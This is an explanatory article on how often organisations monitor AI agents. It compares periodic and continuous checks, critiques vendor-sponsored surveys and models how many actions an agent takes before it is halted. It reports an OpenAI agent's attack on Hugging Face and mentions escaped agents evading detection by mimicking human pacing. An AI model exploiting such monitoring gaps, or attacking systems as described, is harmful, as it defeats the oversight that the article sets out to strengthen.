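# How often AI agents are monitored: periodic checks, continuous monitoring and machine-speed activity

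## What periodic and continuous monitoring of an AI agent mean

Monitoring an AI agent means gathering information about what it does in service so that someone can notice and correct problems. Some organisations read through an agent's records once a week or quarter, while others run software that examines each step within moments. In a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 59% of respondents described their monitoring as periodic, meaning done at intervals.

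The terminology is unsettled. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any type of measurement as monitoring, including data collection. By that definition, a company that stores logs and never opens them is monitoring. They also report a question raised at NIST's 2025 expert workshops: "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The question has practical importance because US federal agencies already face requirements that use the word.

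### Agents, actions and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools. Definitions differ slightly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent only as a system with tools it can use to act, such as running code or calling outside services. The definition by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* adds that an agent runs in a loop and works out for itself how to accomplish the task. A chatbot may also use tools, but mainly to answer the current request.

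The model only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, requests in a fixed format that name a tool and supply its inputs, such as a command to run or an address to send an email to. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Tool calls are the natural unit for counting actions. An action here is any step by which the agent affects or queries a system, so reading a file counts as well as deleting one.

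A single action leaves traces in several places. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's record from a database. The scaffold's log can hold the tool call, its inputs, the result and the time. The database's own access log records the account that issued the command. Network equipment may show that two machines exchanged data, but usually not why. If the organisation keeps the model's written reasoning, it may include a passage from just before the call about why the record should be deleted.

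These records differ in what a reviewer can learn from them. In *Beyond Zero*, a security design, Valente and Zalewski (2026), two members of Alphabet's security staff, want the agent's prompts and plans alongside the server logs so that a reviewer can compare an access with what the user wanted. However, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, a log may contain every command and its exact time but nothing about the agent's permissions, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether a deletion was allowed.

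### Recording, examining, alerting and stopping

"Monitoring" covers four activities that don't always occur together. Recording means writing down what happened. Examining means that a person or a program reviews the activity to find problems. Alerting means sending a finding to someone who can act on it, and stopping means preventing the agent from continuing.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Every refund is logged within a fraction of a second, day and night, but an employee reads the log only on Mondays at 9 a.m. At 2 a.m. one Tuesday, the agent starts refunding orders that no customer has returned. The log records the amount and time of each wrong refund, but nobody reads it until 151 hours later. The shop's manager could truthfully say on a questionnaire that the shop logs its agent continuously, but its monitoring is periodic because someone checks the log only once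 a week.

The shop could use a program that reads each entry as it arrives and emails warnings. If the same employee checks that inbox only on Mondays, the shop gains very little from examining entries continuously, because nobody reads the warnings until then.

Activity can also be examined without keeping lasting records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a messaging app whose filter deletes harmful messages immediately without keeping a chat history. The paper notes that some cloud providers already offered business customers language models with real-time abuse checks but no stored logs. This protects confidential data but leaves investigators little to work with afterwards. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act also puts the duties of logging and human oversight in separate articles, and that keeping a log does not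 satisfy the oversight duty.

### Four arrangements, ordered by delay

What distinguishes the common arrangements is how long a harmful action can stand before anyone or anything examines it.

| Arrangement | When the examination happens | Longest time a harmful action can go unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Check before the action | Before the action takes effect | None; the control can block the action |
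| Continuous monitoring | As the activity occurs, at any hour | As long as the software needs to process it |
| Periodic monitoring | At the next scheduled look | The whole interval, such as a day, a week or a quarter |
| Unscheduled review after the fact | When someone has a reason to look | No limit |

In periodic monitoring, a reviewer reads records of completed actions, and the schedule limits how long after an action the review happens. Continuous monitoring does not by itself prevent the first harmful action either. For example, it can raise an alarm about an email that has already gone out. That may be good enough for most actions, because someone can undo them. Anthropic had its own model classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But for those roughly 8,000 actions, only a check beforehand would have helped.

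Such a check can be a program. In Valente and Zalewski's design, it allows, denies or challenges each attempt to use an individual document or database. A challenge might require a manager's approval. They describe a sales agent that tries to open a confidential strategy document. An older control, which checks only whether the agent and its user may use the application, lets the request through. The proposed control also considers what the user works on and how sensitive the document is. To avoid making people wait, the design computes most of the relevant facts in advance and leaves slower analysis of unusual patterns for afterwards. The paper describes Google's goals and does not measure how many bad actions the checks catch.

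A person can also do the checking, but users tend to approve fewer actions individually as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default for the user's approval of each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between two user messages) in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That may be right, but an interruption shows only that the user was looking at that moment. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, participants said that they rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never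 looked at its reasoning unprompted.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither approving every action nor reviewing occasionally suits a busy agent. In its example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. Approving every reply would save her little work over writing them herself, but if she only reviews general patterns now and then, she will miss the one message that broke a confidence. The paper proposes that she write rules in advance, including the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to her, so that she steps in when those conditions arise instead of on a schedule. Because it is difficult to think of the right conditions beforehand, the paper also recommends that she inspect the results and revise the rules after each round.

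### From the first harmful action to containment

The damage an agent can do depends on the total time until it can no longer act, which includes both the wait for the next check and the response that follows. In the shop, the wait until Monday morning's check is 151 hours. Suppose recognition then takes two hours, as the employee compares refunds with returned goods and sees that something is wrong. Her report spends three hours in triage, the sorting of alerts to decide which need investigation, and disabling the agent's access to payments takes one more hour. Containment comes 157 hours after the first wrong refund.

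The detection delay is the time from the first harmful action until someone or something recognises it as harmful. The time to halt is the time from that recognition until the agent can no longer act, including triage. In the example, the detection delay is 153 hours and the time to halt is four hours.

More frequent monitoring directly shortens only the wait. If the shop installs a program that flags the first wrong refund immediately, the alert arrives at two on Tuesday morning, and nobody is on duty to see it until nine. Triage still takes three hours and cutting off access still takes one, so the agent issues refunds for eleven hours, down from 157. Nearly all of the remaining time is time to halt, which examining the log even faster would not reduce. To shorten it, the shop would need someone on call or a program with the authority to suspend payments by itself.

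Examining an agent's activity more often can lengthen the later stages. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, reports that software for detecting malicious employees produces far more false alarms than analysts can review, and that human review of every flagged event is too slow during a real attack. An organisation that replaces weekly reading with live alerts, without adding people, may only shift the delay from waiting for the next reading to waiting for someone to review the alerts.

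A live monitor can still miss harm because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it has to decide immediately and can only catch what is identifiable at that moment. It suits clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools, a cap on usage or a prohibition on sending out sensitive data. Harm that builds up over many individually harmless actions may only become visible when someone reads a month of records together. There is a case for keeping periodic reviews after installing a live monitor, and what they find can become new rules for it.

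Closing a chat window may not be enough to halt an agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents (the title stands for "systematisation of knowledge"), recommends pausing the tools through which the agent affects other systems, revoking its credentials and restricting its outgoing network traffic, while preserving the session's state for investigators. Whoever halts an agent also has to find any other agents it started to do parts of its task, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had started others.

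### Why routines built for employees fit badly

Many security teams already monitor staff for unusual behaviour. They usually build a profile of each person's normal hours, applications and data use, then flag departures from it. To the extent that this works, it is because people have fairly regular habits and act fairly slowly.

Neither assumption holds for agents. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, notes that activity at 3 am may be a warning sign in an employee but means nothing in an agent, and that an agent may contact dozens of services within seconds during one ordinary job. Valente and Zalewski say a monitor should catch anomalies such as a person opening 500% more files than their colleagues, but an agent asked to summarise an archive could quickly exceed that. A security team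 that applies the staff rule to agents will get many false alarms, but exempting agents lets a misbehaving one go unnoticed.

Office hours used to give some protection too. When staff leave at five on Friday and return at nine on Monday, nobody looks for 64 hours, but not much happens either. An agent keeps working all weekend. It can also run in many copies at once, and Chan and colleagues note that these copies may do harm together even when none does anything wrong alone. For example, they may overload a server with requests that would be harmless from a single agent.

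As a remedy, TechRadar's author proposes a separate profile of normal behaviour for each agent: which applications it uses, what data it changes, and with what privileges. His employer is in the security business, so the proposal calls for some caution, and the general approach has a mixed record. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. One security engineer said of years of attempts to flag anomalous server or browser behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that", and had found that hand-written descriptions of known threats worked better. The paper also rates round-the-clock activity as a low-value sign of an escaped system, because an agent can easily adopt human pacing. An agent inside a company has a known owner and a stated job, so its normal behaviour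 ought to be easier to profile than that of an unknown system on the internet. The profile will still go out of date whenever someone gives the agent a new task or wider permissions.

### The organisation that runs the agent and the one it reaches

The shop monitors its own agent, but its refunds go through a payment company that has its own logs and monitoring schedule. Chan and colleagues distinguish the deployer, the organisation that operates an agent and serves it to users, from the provider of a tool or service that the agent contacts. The deployer can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while the service provider sees only the requests it receives.

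The shop and the payment company can each notice things the other would miss. The shop can compare the refunds with its returns and, if it has kept the agent's reasoning, read that too. The payment company has neither, but it may spot within minutes that one account is issuing refunds at fifty times its usual rate. The shop can shut the agent down, while the payment company can block the account, which stops the refunds but leaves the agent free to carry on elsewhere. Two organisations in these positions need not have a contract with each other. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the agents were OpenAI's.

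A service provider may not know that it is dealing with an agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents attach an identifier to their requests, but Rao and colleagues found in 2026 that such identifiers were neither standardised nor mature. A third-party company that supplies the underlying model also has only a partial view. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably group its customers' separate requests into sessions, so it sees individual tool calls without their sequence, and it cannot tell whether a person later reviews the result.

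Combining these records would help, but activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent. Rao and colleagues cite privacy promises to business customers as a further barrier. Until the two sides share their records, each relies on its own monitoring schedule. A payment company that examines traffic continuously gains nothing from the shop's Monday check, and the shop learns of an alarm at the payment company only if someone there calls.

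## Surveys of how often organisations check their agents and how fast they could stop them

Outsiders rarely learn how often a company checks its AI agents, so most evidence on how common each arrangement is comes from surveys. The most direct is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, published in April 2026. Its 59% figure for periodic monitoring comes from a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Other surveys cover what happens after someone notices a problem, including how long the investigation takes and whether anyone knows how quickly the system could be shut down.

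### What the 59% covers

Only 16% of respondents reported real-time, continuous monitoring, according to *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), a blog post for Token Security, which commissioned the survey. The alliance's summary and press release omit this figure. If the figure is right, the two answers account for 75% of the 418 respondents, and about 105 gave some other answer.

Simko writes that everyone outside the 16% relies on "point-in-time oversight". That would put the periodic share at 84%, but the alliance's figure is 59%. Some of the other 25% may look at an agent only after an alert or a complaint, some may not monitor at all, and some may not have known the answer. The report advises moving from periodic oversight towards "more continuous or event-driven detection models", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two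 Thirds of Firms*, so event-driven monitoring may have been one of the options. That is a guess, because neither the summary nor the press release includes the question or the list of answers. It is also unclear whether 59% of respondents chose a single "periodic" option or whether the alliance added up several, such as daily, weekly and quarterly.

The word covers everything from an hourly scan to a quarterly reading, and a harmful action can go unreviewed about 2,160 times as long under the second as under the first. Respondents may also have had different activities in mind. In the same survey, 68% said they conduct permission reviews, which Simko calls periodic. Some may have counted these reviews as monitoring, although a permission review establishes what an agent is allowed to do and can be completed without looking at anything the agent has done.

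A more useful question would be, "If an agent did something harmful at six on a Friday evening, how many hours would pass before a person or a program examined the action?" The answers would be comparable between organisations.

### What agents may do between checks

The Cloud Security Alliance interprets periodic monitoring as part of a system of checkpoints and escalation. In its survey, 53% of respondents let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have a person review riskier actions. Its press release, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), also reports that 24% keep a person involved in most tasks and 13% run their agents fully autonomously.

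On this reading, many organisations choose periodic monitoring deliberately, having people review risky actions beforehand and the rest later. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) similarly describes many organisations as letting agents work within limits and intervening when the risk increases, rather than trying to stop every action in real time. This is reasonable as long as they sort actions by risk correctly. If an agent may delete temporary files on its own and it deletes one that is the only copy of a contract, nobody will notice until the next check.

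The survey also covered what happens when an agent attempts something outside its assigned job. Of respondents' organisations, 38% require human approval, 24% require only a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. How often organisations check their agents matters most in the log-only group, because the action goes ahead and stands until someone reads the entry.

An organisation can require approval for an action or block it only if something recognises the overreach at the time. In total, 49% of respondents claimed to do one or the other, about three times the 16% who reportedly monitor in real time. Both figures can be true, because a permission system can hold an action that falls outside an agent's scope even if nobody watches what the agent does within it. But I suspect that some respondents described their written policy, which doesn't help much if no software enforces it.

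### The gap between confidence and discovery

In the same survey, 68% of respondents said they were highly confident in their visibility into agents. Yet 82% had discovered an agent in the past year that their security or IT staff hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Since 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least 50% of respondents must belong to both groups.

These answers can be consistent. Someone who found unknown agents last spring and then bought software to search for more may have had good reason to feel confident by January. The Cloud Security Alliance explains the answers differently, by distinguishing a reasonable sense of what is running, which is enough for daily operations, from assurance that every agent is known and under control.

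*65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) summarises a webinar in which Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, made a similar point. He said that many security leaders first answer that they have visibility, then change their answer as the conversation goes deeper. They can see the deployments they approved but miss coding agents on employees' own machines and experiments that never went through approval. Token Security sells software that finds such agents, but his explanation fits where respondents found them. Of those surveyed, 51% named internal automation or scripting environments, and 40% named workflows that developers had created.

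Reported confidence also depends heavily on the question. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a separate survey for Zenity, another vendor of agent security. Only 16% of respondents had high confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had low or no confidence. Okta, an identity-management company, surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), and fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access or what they were authorised to do. Knowing that an agent exists is much easier than recognising that it has started to misbehave, so the 68% and 16% figures may both reflect honest answers.

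The 59% and the 16% describe, at best, how organisations monitor the agents they know about. A company may truthfully report continuous monitoring of its ten approved agents while an eleventh, built by a developer over a weekend, runs unmonitored. Only 21% of respondents have a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% are highly confident that they fully retire them. An agent that is forgotten and left running after its project ends may keep its credentials long after anyone has stopped reading its logs.

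### Whether periodic monitoring goes with more incidents

Of the 418 respondents, 65% reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year. Simko mentions this rate right beside the shortage of continuous monitoring, but the alliance's published findings don't compare incident rates between organisations that monitor periodically and those that monitor continuously. Without that comparison, the survey can't show that periodic monitoring causes incidents, or even that the two are correlated.

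The comparison would be hard to interpret anyway. A company may install continuous monitoring because it had an incident, which would make continuous monitoring look dangerous. Better monitoring also finds problems that a quarterly check would miss, so the companies that use it could report more incidents. And companies with hundreds of agents probably have more incidents and more monitoring than companies with three. A researcher would need to know how many agents each organisation ran, when it changed its monitoring, and how long each harmful action went unnoticed.

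Reported incident rates vary a lot between surveys. In the Zenity survey, which the alliance ran a few months earlier with a similar group of professionals, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent, 18 points below the 65% in the later survey. With random samples of these sizes, chance would explain a difference of only about 6.5 points. Wording may account for part of the gap, since Simko describes the 65% as covering incidents with "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", which is a broader category. A survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents' connections to other systems, put the rate at 88%, but the three figures together don't establish a trend.

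### Who answered and who paid

The alliance's 418 respondents were not a random sample, and the usual margin of error covers only the chance variation in who is selected at random. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.59 and *n* = 418, that would be 4.7 percentage points either way.

The entry page for a Cloud Security Alliance survey on agents, *The Age of Autonomous Action*, appears to be the one for this survey. It invited volunteers to answer about 29 questions in five minutes and offered a prize draw for gift cards and a pair of earphones. At about ten seconds per question, respondents had too little time to ask a colleague how often anyone opens the logs before ticking "periodic". Volunteers may also differ from other professionals, for example because people who have just dealt with a misbehaving agent are more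 interested in the subject.

Token Security financed the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the alliance's analysts, who then analysed the answers themselves. The company sells products for securing agents, so it benefits from results that make current practice look inadequate. A sponsor can influence results through the choice of questions and definitions without changing any answers. For instance, a broad definition of "incident" will produce a high incident rate. Respondents have the opposite incentive because they are describing their own employer and often their own work. Someone who glances at a dashboard once a month may choose "periodic" rather than admit to no monitoring. The 59% figure could therefore be biased in either direction.

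Sponsors' retellings are easier to check. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that, among respondents who had incidents, 61% cited data exposure and 35% cited financial losses. Simko writes that one in three enterprises reports financial losses from agent incidents, but only 65% of respondents had incidents, so the share of all respondents is about 23%. Likewise, his "six in ten" with data exposure should be about four in ten. Token Security's download page, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), gives the figure for data exposure as 61% of *incidents*. That is a different quantity, because a company counts among the 61% of respondents even if only one of its ten incidents exposed data.

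Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, similarly went beyond the data in the press release for his company's survey, calling scope violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". Only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their permissions, but 53% said it happens occasionally or sometimes.

These problems don't prove that the underlying answers are wrong, but they are a reason to trust the 59%, which the alliance published itself, more than the 16%, which comes from the same blog post as the inflated loss figure. Greenberg's news article *65% of Orgs Reported AI Agent-related Incidents Last Year* gives the share with periodic monitoring as 95%, apparently by swapping the digits of 59.

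### How fast organisations could halt an AI system

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security and governance specialists, asked more than 3,400 people how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% said they didn't know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

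A respondent who doesn't know how fast their organisation could stop an agent may still work for one that can act quickly. The poll included auditors and privacy officers, and a privacy officer has little reason to know how the operations team revokes an agent's credentials. But whoever receives an alert at night needs to know the procedure or be able to reach someone who does.

The estimates of within an hour deserve some doubt too. Only 12% of respondents said that their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly, according to ISACA (2026). Even if all of them were among the 32% who said they could halt a system within an hour, at least 20% of all respondents gave that estimate without a documented and regularly tested process. They may be right, since switching off a single chatbot can be simple, but an agent that has started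 other agents and holds credentials for several services is harder to stop. In its release of the full poll, ISACA (2026) reports that a further 39% don't know whether they have a documented process.

ISACA also asked how people oversee what AI systems do, and the answers resemble the arrangements described earlier, which differ in how soon a person checks. Humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution at 36% of respondents' organisations. At 26%, people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and at 11% they step in only after an alert. Another 20% of respondents didn't know. The 26% can't be compared directly with the alliance's 59% for periodic monitoring, because the questions differ. ISACA's question covered AI systems in general, including ones that only draft text for an employee to approve, and an organisation that approves most actions beforehand may also read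 the logs every month.

ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) gives separate results for Europe, from 681 respondents polled between 6 and 22 February. Of these, 59% didn't know how fast they could halt a system, and 21% said they could do it within half an hour. Approval before most actions was slightly more common than in the global results, at 40%, while the share reviewing decisions afterwards was the same, at 26%.

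No more than 20% of the European respondents gave a time of over half an hour, so the figures don't support ISACA's conclusion that a compromised system could run unchecked for that long in most organisations. That conclusion depends on treating everyone who didn't know as if they had given a slow time. ISACA doesn't sell a monitoring product, but it does sell training and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, so it too gains from a finding that organisations are unprepared.

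### Hours from detection to remedy

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 58% of respondents said that detection and response take five hours or longer. The alliance ran the survey online in September and November 2025 and received 445 responses. As with the Token survey, the sponsor, in this case Zenity, paid for the work and helped to write the questions.

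This figure covers both detection and response, so the slow group can include companies that rarely read their logs and companies that get instant alerts but need six hours to investigate them. If the 58% refers to all respondents, some of the answers must be estimates. Only 47% reported an agent incident, so at least 11 of the 58 percentage points come from people who reported none.

Abnormal AI, which sells software that detects unusual behaviour, measured response times from a later starting point. It surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, as IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026), just over half said they typically need at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish investigating and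 fixing it. The question covered anomalies of every kind, including an employee's unusual sign-in, not only those involving agents.

Remedying an incident also takes longer than halting an agent. A security team may suspend an account within ten minutes, then spend the rest of the day working out what happened and restoring files. The four-hour figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the time to halt an agent than to an estimate of it, and Abnormal AI's result is compatible with ISACA's 32% who think they could halt a system within an hour.

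About 72% of the survey's respondents said their organisation was better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human identities, the accounts that software uses, than by people. Yet 76.2% keep a profile of normal behaviour for employees' sign-ins, while only about half keep one for AI agents. Respondents may have been thinking of traditional software. An account that runs the same backup every night is easier to profile than any employee, but an agent may take different steps each time. Nearly half said they were not at all effective at establishing what is normal for an agent.

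A security chief cited by Help Net Security described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can create and delete on demand. A security team may see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it. Even an hourly check would happen long after such an agent had gone, so the reviewer would have to work from whatever records remained.

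### The 21% with "runtime visibility" and other nearby figures

Another widely repeated statistic is that 21% of organisations have runtime visibility, meaning they can see what their agents are doing while they do it. Claw Times, summarising a VentureBeat article, attributes the figure to Gravitee's survey of 919 executives and practitioners. If the attribution is right, the figure comes close to measuring continuous monitoring and is not far from Token's 16%.

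A very similar claim had appeared months earlier, based on a different survey. In December 2025, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that 21% of organisations had complete visibility across agents' behaviour, permissions, tool use or data access, and credited a survey by the security vendor Akto. Akto's own press release used nearly the same words. But in the table of findings for Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025), the 21% is the share of organisations with a fully maintained, up-to-date inventory of their agents and of the connections through which those agents reach tools. An organisation can keep such an inventory without ever checking what its agents do.

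Akto's sample was also small. In Akto's press release (2025), 31.7% of organisations were experimenting with agents, 23.8% were running pilots and 38.6% had wider deployments. These percentages exactly match 32, 24 and 39 people out of 101. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on 21% would be about 8 points either way.

Someone may have attached Akto's number to Gravitee's survey. Surveys can also arrive at 21% independently, and several have. In a survey for the identity company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 21% maintain a real-time registry of their agents and another 32% keep records that are not in real time. The Token survey found that 21% have a formal decommissioning process. A 21% figure quoted without its survey question is therefore hard to trace to its source.

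Gravitee's own announcements emphasise a different figure. In a press release for its software, Gravitee (2026) states that 47% of enterprise agents operate without oversight, which it also describes as "without active monitoring or security". This is a share of agents, while the alliance's 59% is a share of respondents. It doesn't show how often anyone checks the other 53%. To estimate the share without oversight, respondents need to know how many agents their company has, which is doubtful if most companies keep finding new ones. The sample is also uncertain. A methodology note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* describes 750 technology leaders in the US and UK, surveyed in December 2025, whereas the Claw Times summary gives a sample of 919 people.

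Another survey, Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), found that only 7% of respondents enforce their AI governance rules in real time. The security vendor Netskope distributes the report. Enforcement is harder than monitoring because the software must stop an action as well as detect it.

### How the results compare

| Survey and sponsor | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
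|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | How the organisation monitors agents | 59% periodic; 16% in real time, according to the sponsor |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | The same 418 | Response when an agent exceeds its scope | 38% require approval, 24% log it, 11% block it |
| ISACA, own poll | Over 3,400 professionals | Time needed to halt an AI system | 56% don't know, 32% within an hour, 7% longer |
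| ISACA, European respondents | 681 professionals, February 2026 | Time needed to halt an AI system | 59% don't know, 21% within half an hour |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Time for detection and response | 58% five hours or longer |
| Help Net Security, on Abnormal AI's survey | 525 security professionals at organisations with over 1,000 employees | Time from detecting any anomaly to remedying it | Just over half at least four hours |
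| Akto, own survey | About 101, judging by its percentages | Whether the inventory of agents is complete and current | 21% |
| Gravitee, own survey | 750 or 919, depending on the account | Share of agents without active monitoring or security | 47% of agents |

The surveys agree most clearly that immediate control is rare. Only 16% of respondents said they watch agents in real time, 11% said they automatically block agents that exceed their scope, and 7% said they enforce rules as agents work. All three figures come from vendor-backed surveys, but a sponsor's influence would have to be very large to reduce a majority to figures this low.

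The surveys on speed time different stages, so they agree less than they seem to. Zenity's figure includes detection, Abnormal AI's starts after detection, and ISACA's covers only the time taken to stop the system. The figures also come from different respondents describing different systems, so adding them together would not give a reliable estimate of a typical delay.

No survey in the table separately measures detection delay, the delay that more frequent monitoring can shorten. Respondents would struggle to estimate it, because they can't time incidents that nobody at their organisation has noticed yet.

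## Calculating what an agent can do between two checks

Even without survey data on detection delay, we can estimate how much an agent could do before someone halts it from how often someone looks, how fast the agent works and how quickly someone can stop it. For a realistic working speed, we use the attack on Hugging Face of 9 to 13 July 2026. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions recovered by its investigators. Those actions spanned 107.8 hours, an average of 163 an hour. The other inputs below, such as costs, error rates and caps, are illustrative unless a named source supplies them.

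### From an interval to a number of actions

Suppose an agent takes λ actions per hour and is checked every *T* hours. Let *r* be the response time from the check until the agent can no longer act, which includes recognising the problem, triage and cutting off access. Assume for now that every check leads to recognition of any problem that has begun, and that the agent keeps working at the same rate until someone halts it.

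A harmful episode that begins just before a check waits almost no time for it, and one that begins just after a check waits nearly *T* hours. If the starting moment is random, the average wait is *T*/2. Adding the response time and multiplying by the rate gives:

Mean number of actions before the halt = λ(*T*/2 + *r*)

Largest number of actions before the halt = λ(*T* + *r*)

Both formulas count everything the agent does after the episode begins, including harmless steps. The table uses 163 actions an hour and the four-hour response time from Abnormal AI's survey.

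| Checks | Mean wait | Actions during the wait | Actions including a four-hour response | Share due to the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 84 hours | 13,700 | 14,300 | 5% |
| Daily | 12 hours | 1,960 | 2,610 | 25% |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 80 | 730 | 89% |
| Continuous, with immediate alerts | None | 0 | 650 | 100% |

Going from weekly to daily checks prevents about 11,700 actions on average, and going from daily to hourly prevents another 1,900. With hourly checks in place, shortening the response from four hours to one prevents about 490 more, while switching to continuous monitoring prevents only 80. In general, the response time matters more than the mean wait once *T* is less than 2*r*, which here means checking more often than every eight hours.

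In real schedules, the gaps between checks vary in length. If nobody checks the agent between Friday at 18:00 and Monday at 09:00, an agent that goes wrong as the last person leaves has 63 hours, enough for about 10,300 actions, before anyone starts to respond.

A long gap also raises the mean wait disproportionately, because an episode that begins at a random time is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. For uneven gaps, the mean wait is the sum of the squared gap lengths divided by twice the total length. A team that checks at nine every weekday morning has four gaps of 24 hours and one of 72, so its mean wait is (4 × 24² + 72²)/(2 × 168), or 22.3 hours. The team would probably describe its checks as daily, but its mean wait is nearly twice the 12 hours in the table.

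The agent's rate varies too. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* range from 1,130 actions on Monday 13 July, the day the attack ended, to 7,677 on Saturday 11 July. The agent took 11,569 actions over Saturday and Sunday, compared with about 7,800 for two days at its average rate. A worst-case estimate for an unwatched weekend should therefore use the agent's rate when it is busy.

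### Checks that miss the problem

A reviewer may read the log and see nothing wrong. Suppose that each check leads to recognition with probability *p*, regardless of what happened at earlier checks. On average it then takes 1/*p* checks. The first comes after *T*/2 hours on average, and each further check adds a full interval:

Mean wait = *T*/2 + (1/*p* − 1)*T* = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

If *p* is 1, the wait is *T*/2 as before. If *p* is 0.5, it is 1.5*T*, so missing half the problems at each check triples the wait. With weekly checks, that means 252 hours and about 41,000 actions. The wait also no longer has a firm upper limit, since one problem in 16 would go undetected through four weekly checks. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) uses an equivalent factor in a model of equipment whose failures only an inspection can reveal.

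A careful weekly review can catch a problem about as quickly, on average, as a hasty daily one. If each weekly review has a 90% chance of catching the problem, the mean wait is 103 hours, compared with 108 hours if each daily review has a 20% chance.

The assumption that checks are independent is optimistic. Suppose an agent sends files to an address that resembles a supplier's. A reviewer who misses this on Monday because they don't know the supplier's real address will probably miss it on Tuesday for the same reason. If a kind of check can never reveal a problem, *p* is zero for that problem, and checking more often doesn't help.

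*Optimal policy for periodic inspections with flexible imperfect inspection frequencies* (Jin, Koyama and Yamamoto, 2018) considers equipment that gets accurate but costly periodic inspections, along with cheaper remote ones that can miss a failure. A company could similarly combine an hourly automated scan of its agents with a thorough weekly review. Suppose the scan catches 80% of problems on its first run after they arise and never catches the rest, while the review catches everything. The average wait is half an hour for the scan and 84 hours for the review, so the mean wait across all problems is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 84 = 17.2 hours. Of this, 16.8 hours come from the problems the scan can't catch, so running it every minute would make almost no difference to the mean.

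### Reviewing a sample of actions

At 163 actions an hour, an agent takes about 27,400 actions a week, and few reviewers will read them all. Suppose the reviewer reads a randomly chosen share *s*. Each harmful action has a chance of 1 − *s* of staying out of the sample, so if there are *k* of them, the chance that all stay out is (1 − *s*)^*k*. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore:

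1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

A 1% sample of the log has a 39% chance of including at least one of 50 harmful actions, and a 1% chance of including a single harmful action if there is only one. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50, the reviewer would have to read 5.8% of the log, or about 1,600 actions a week.

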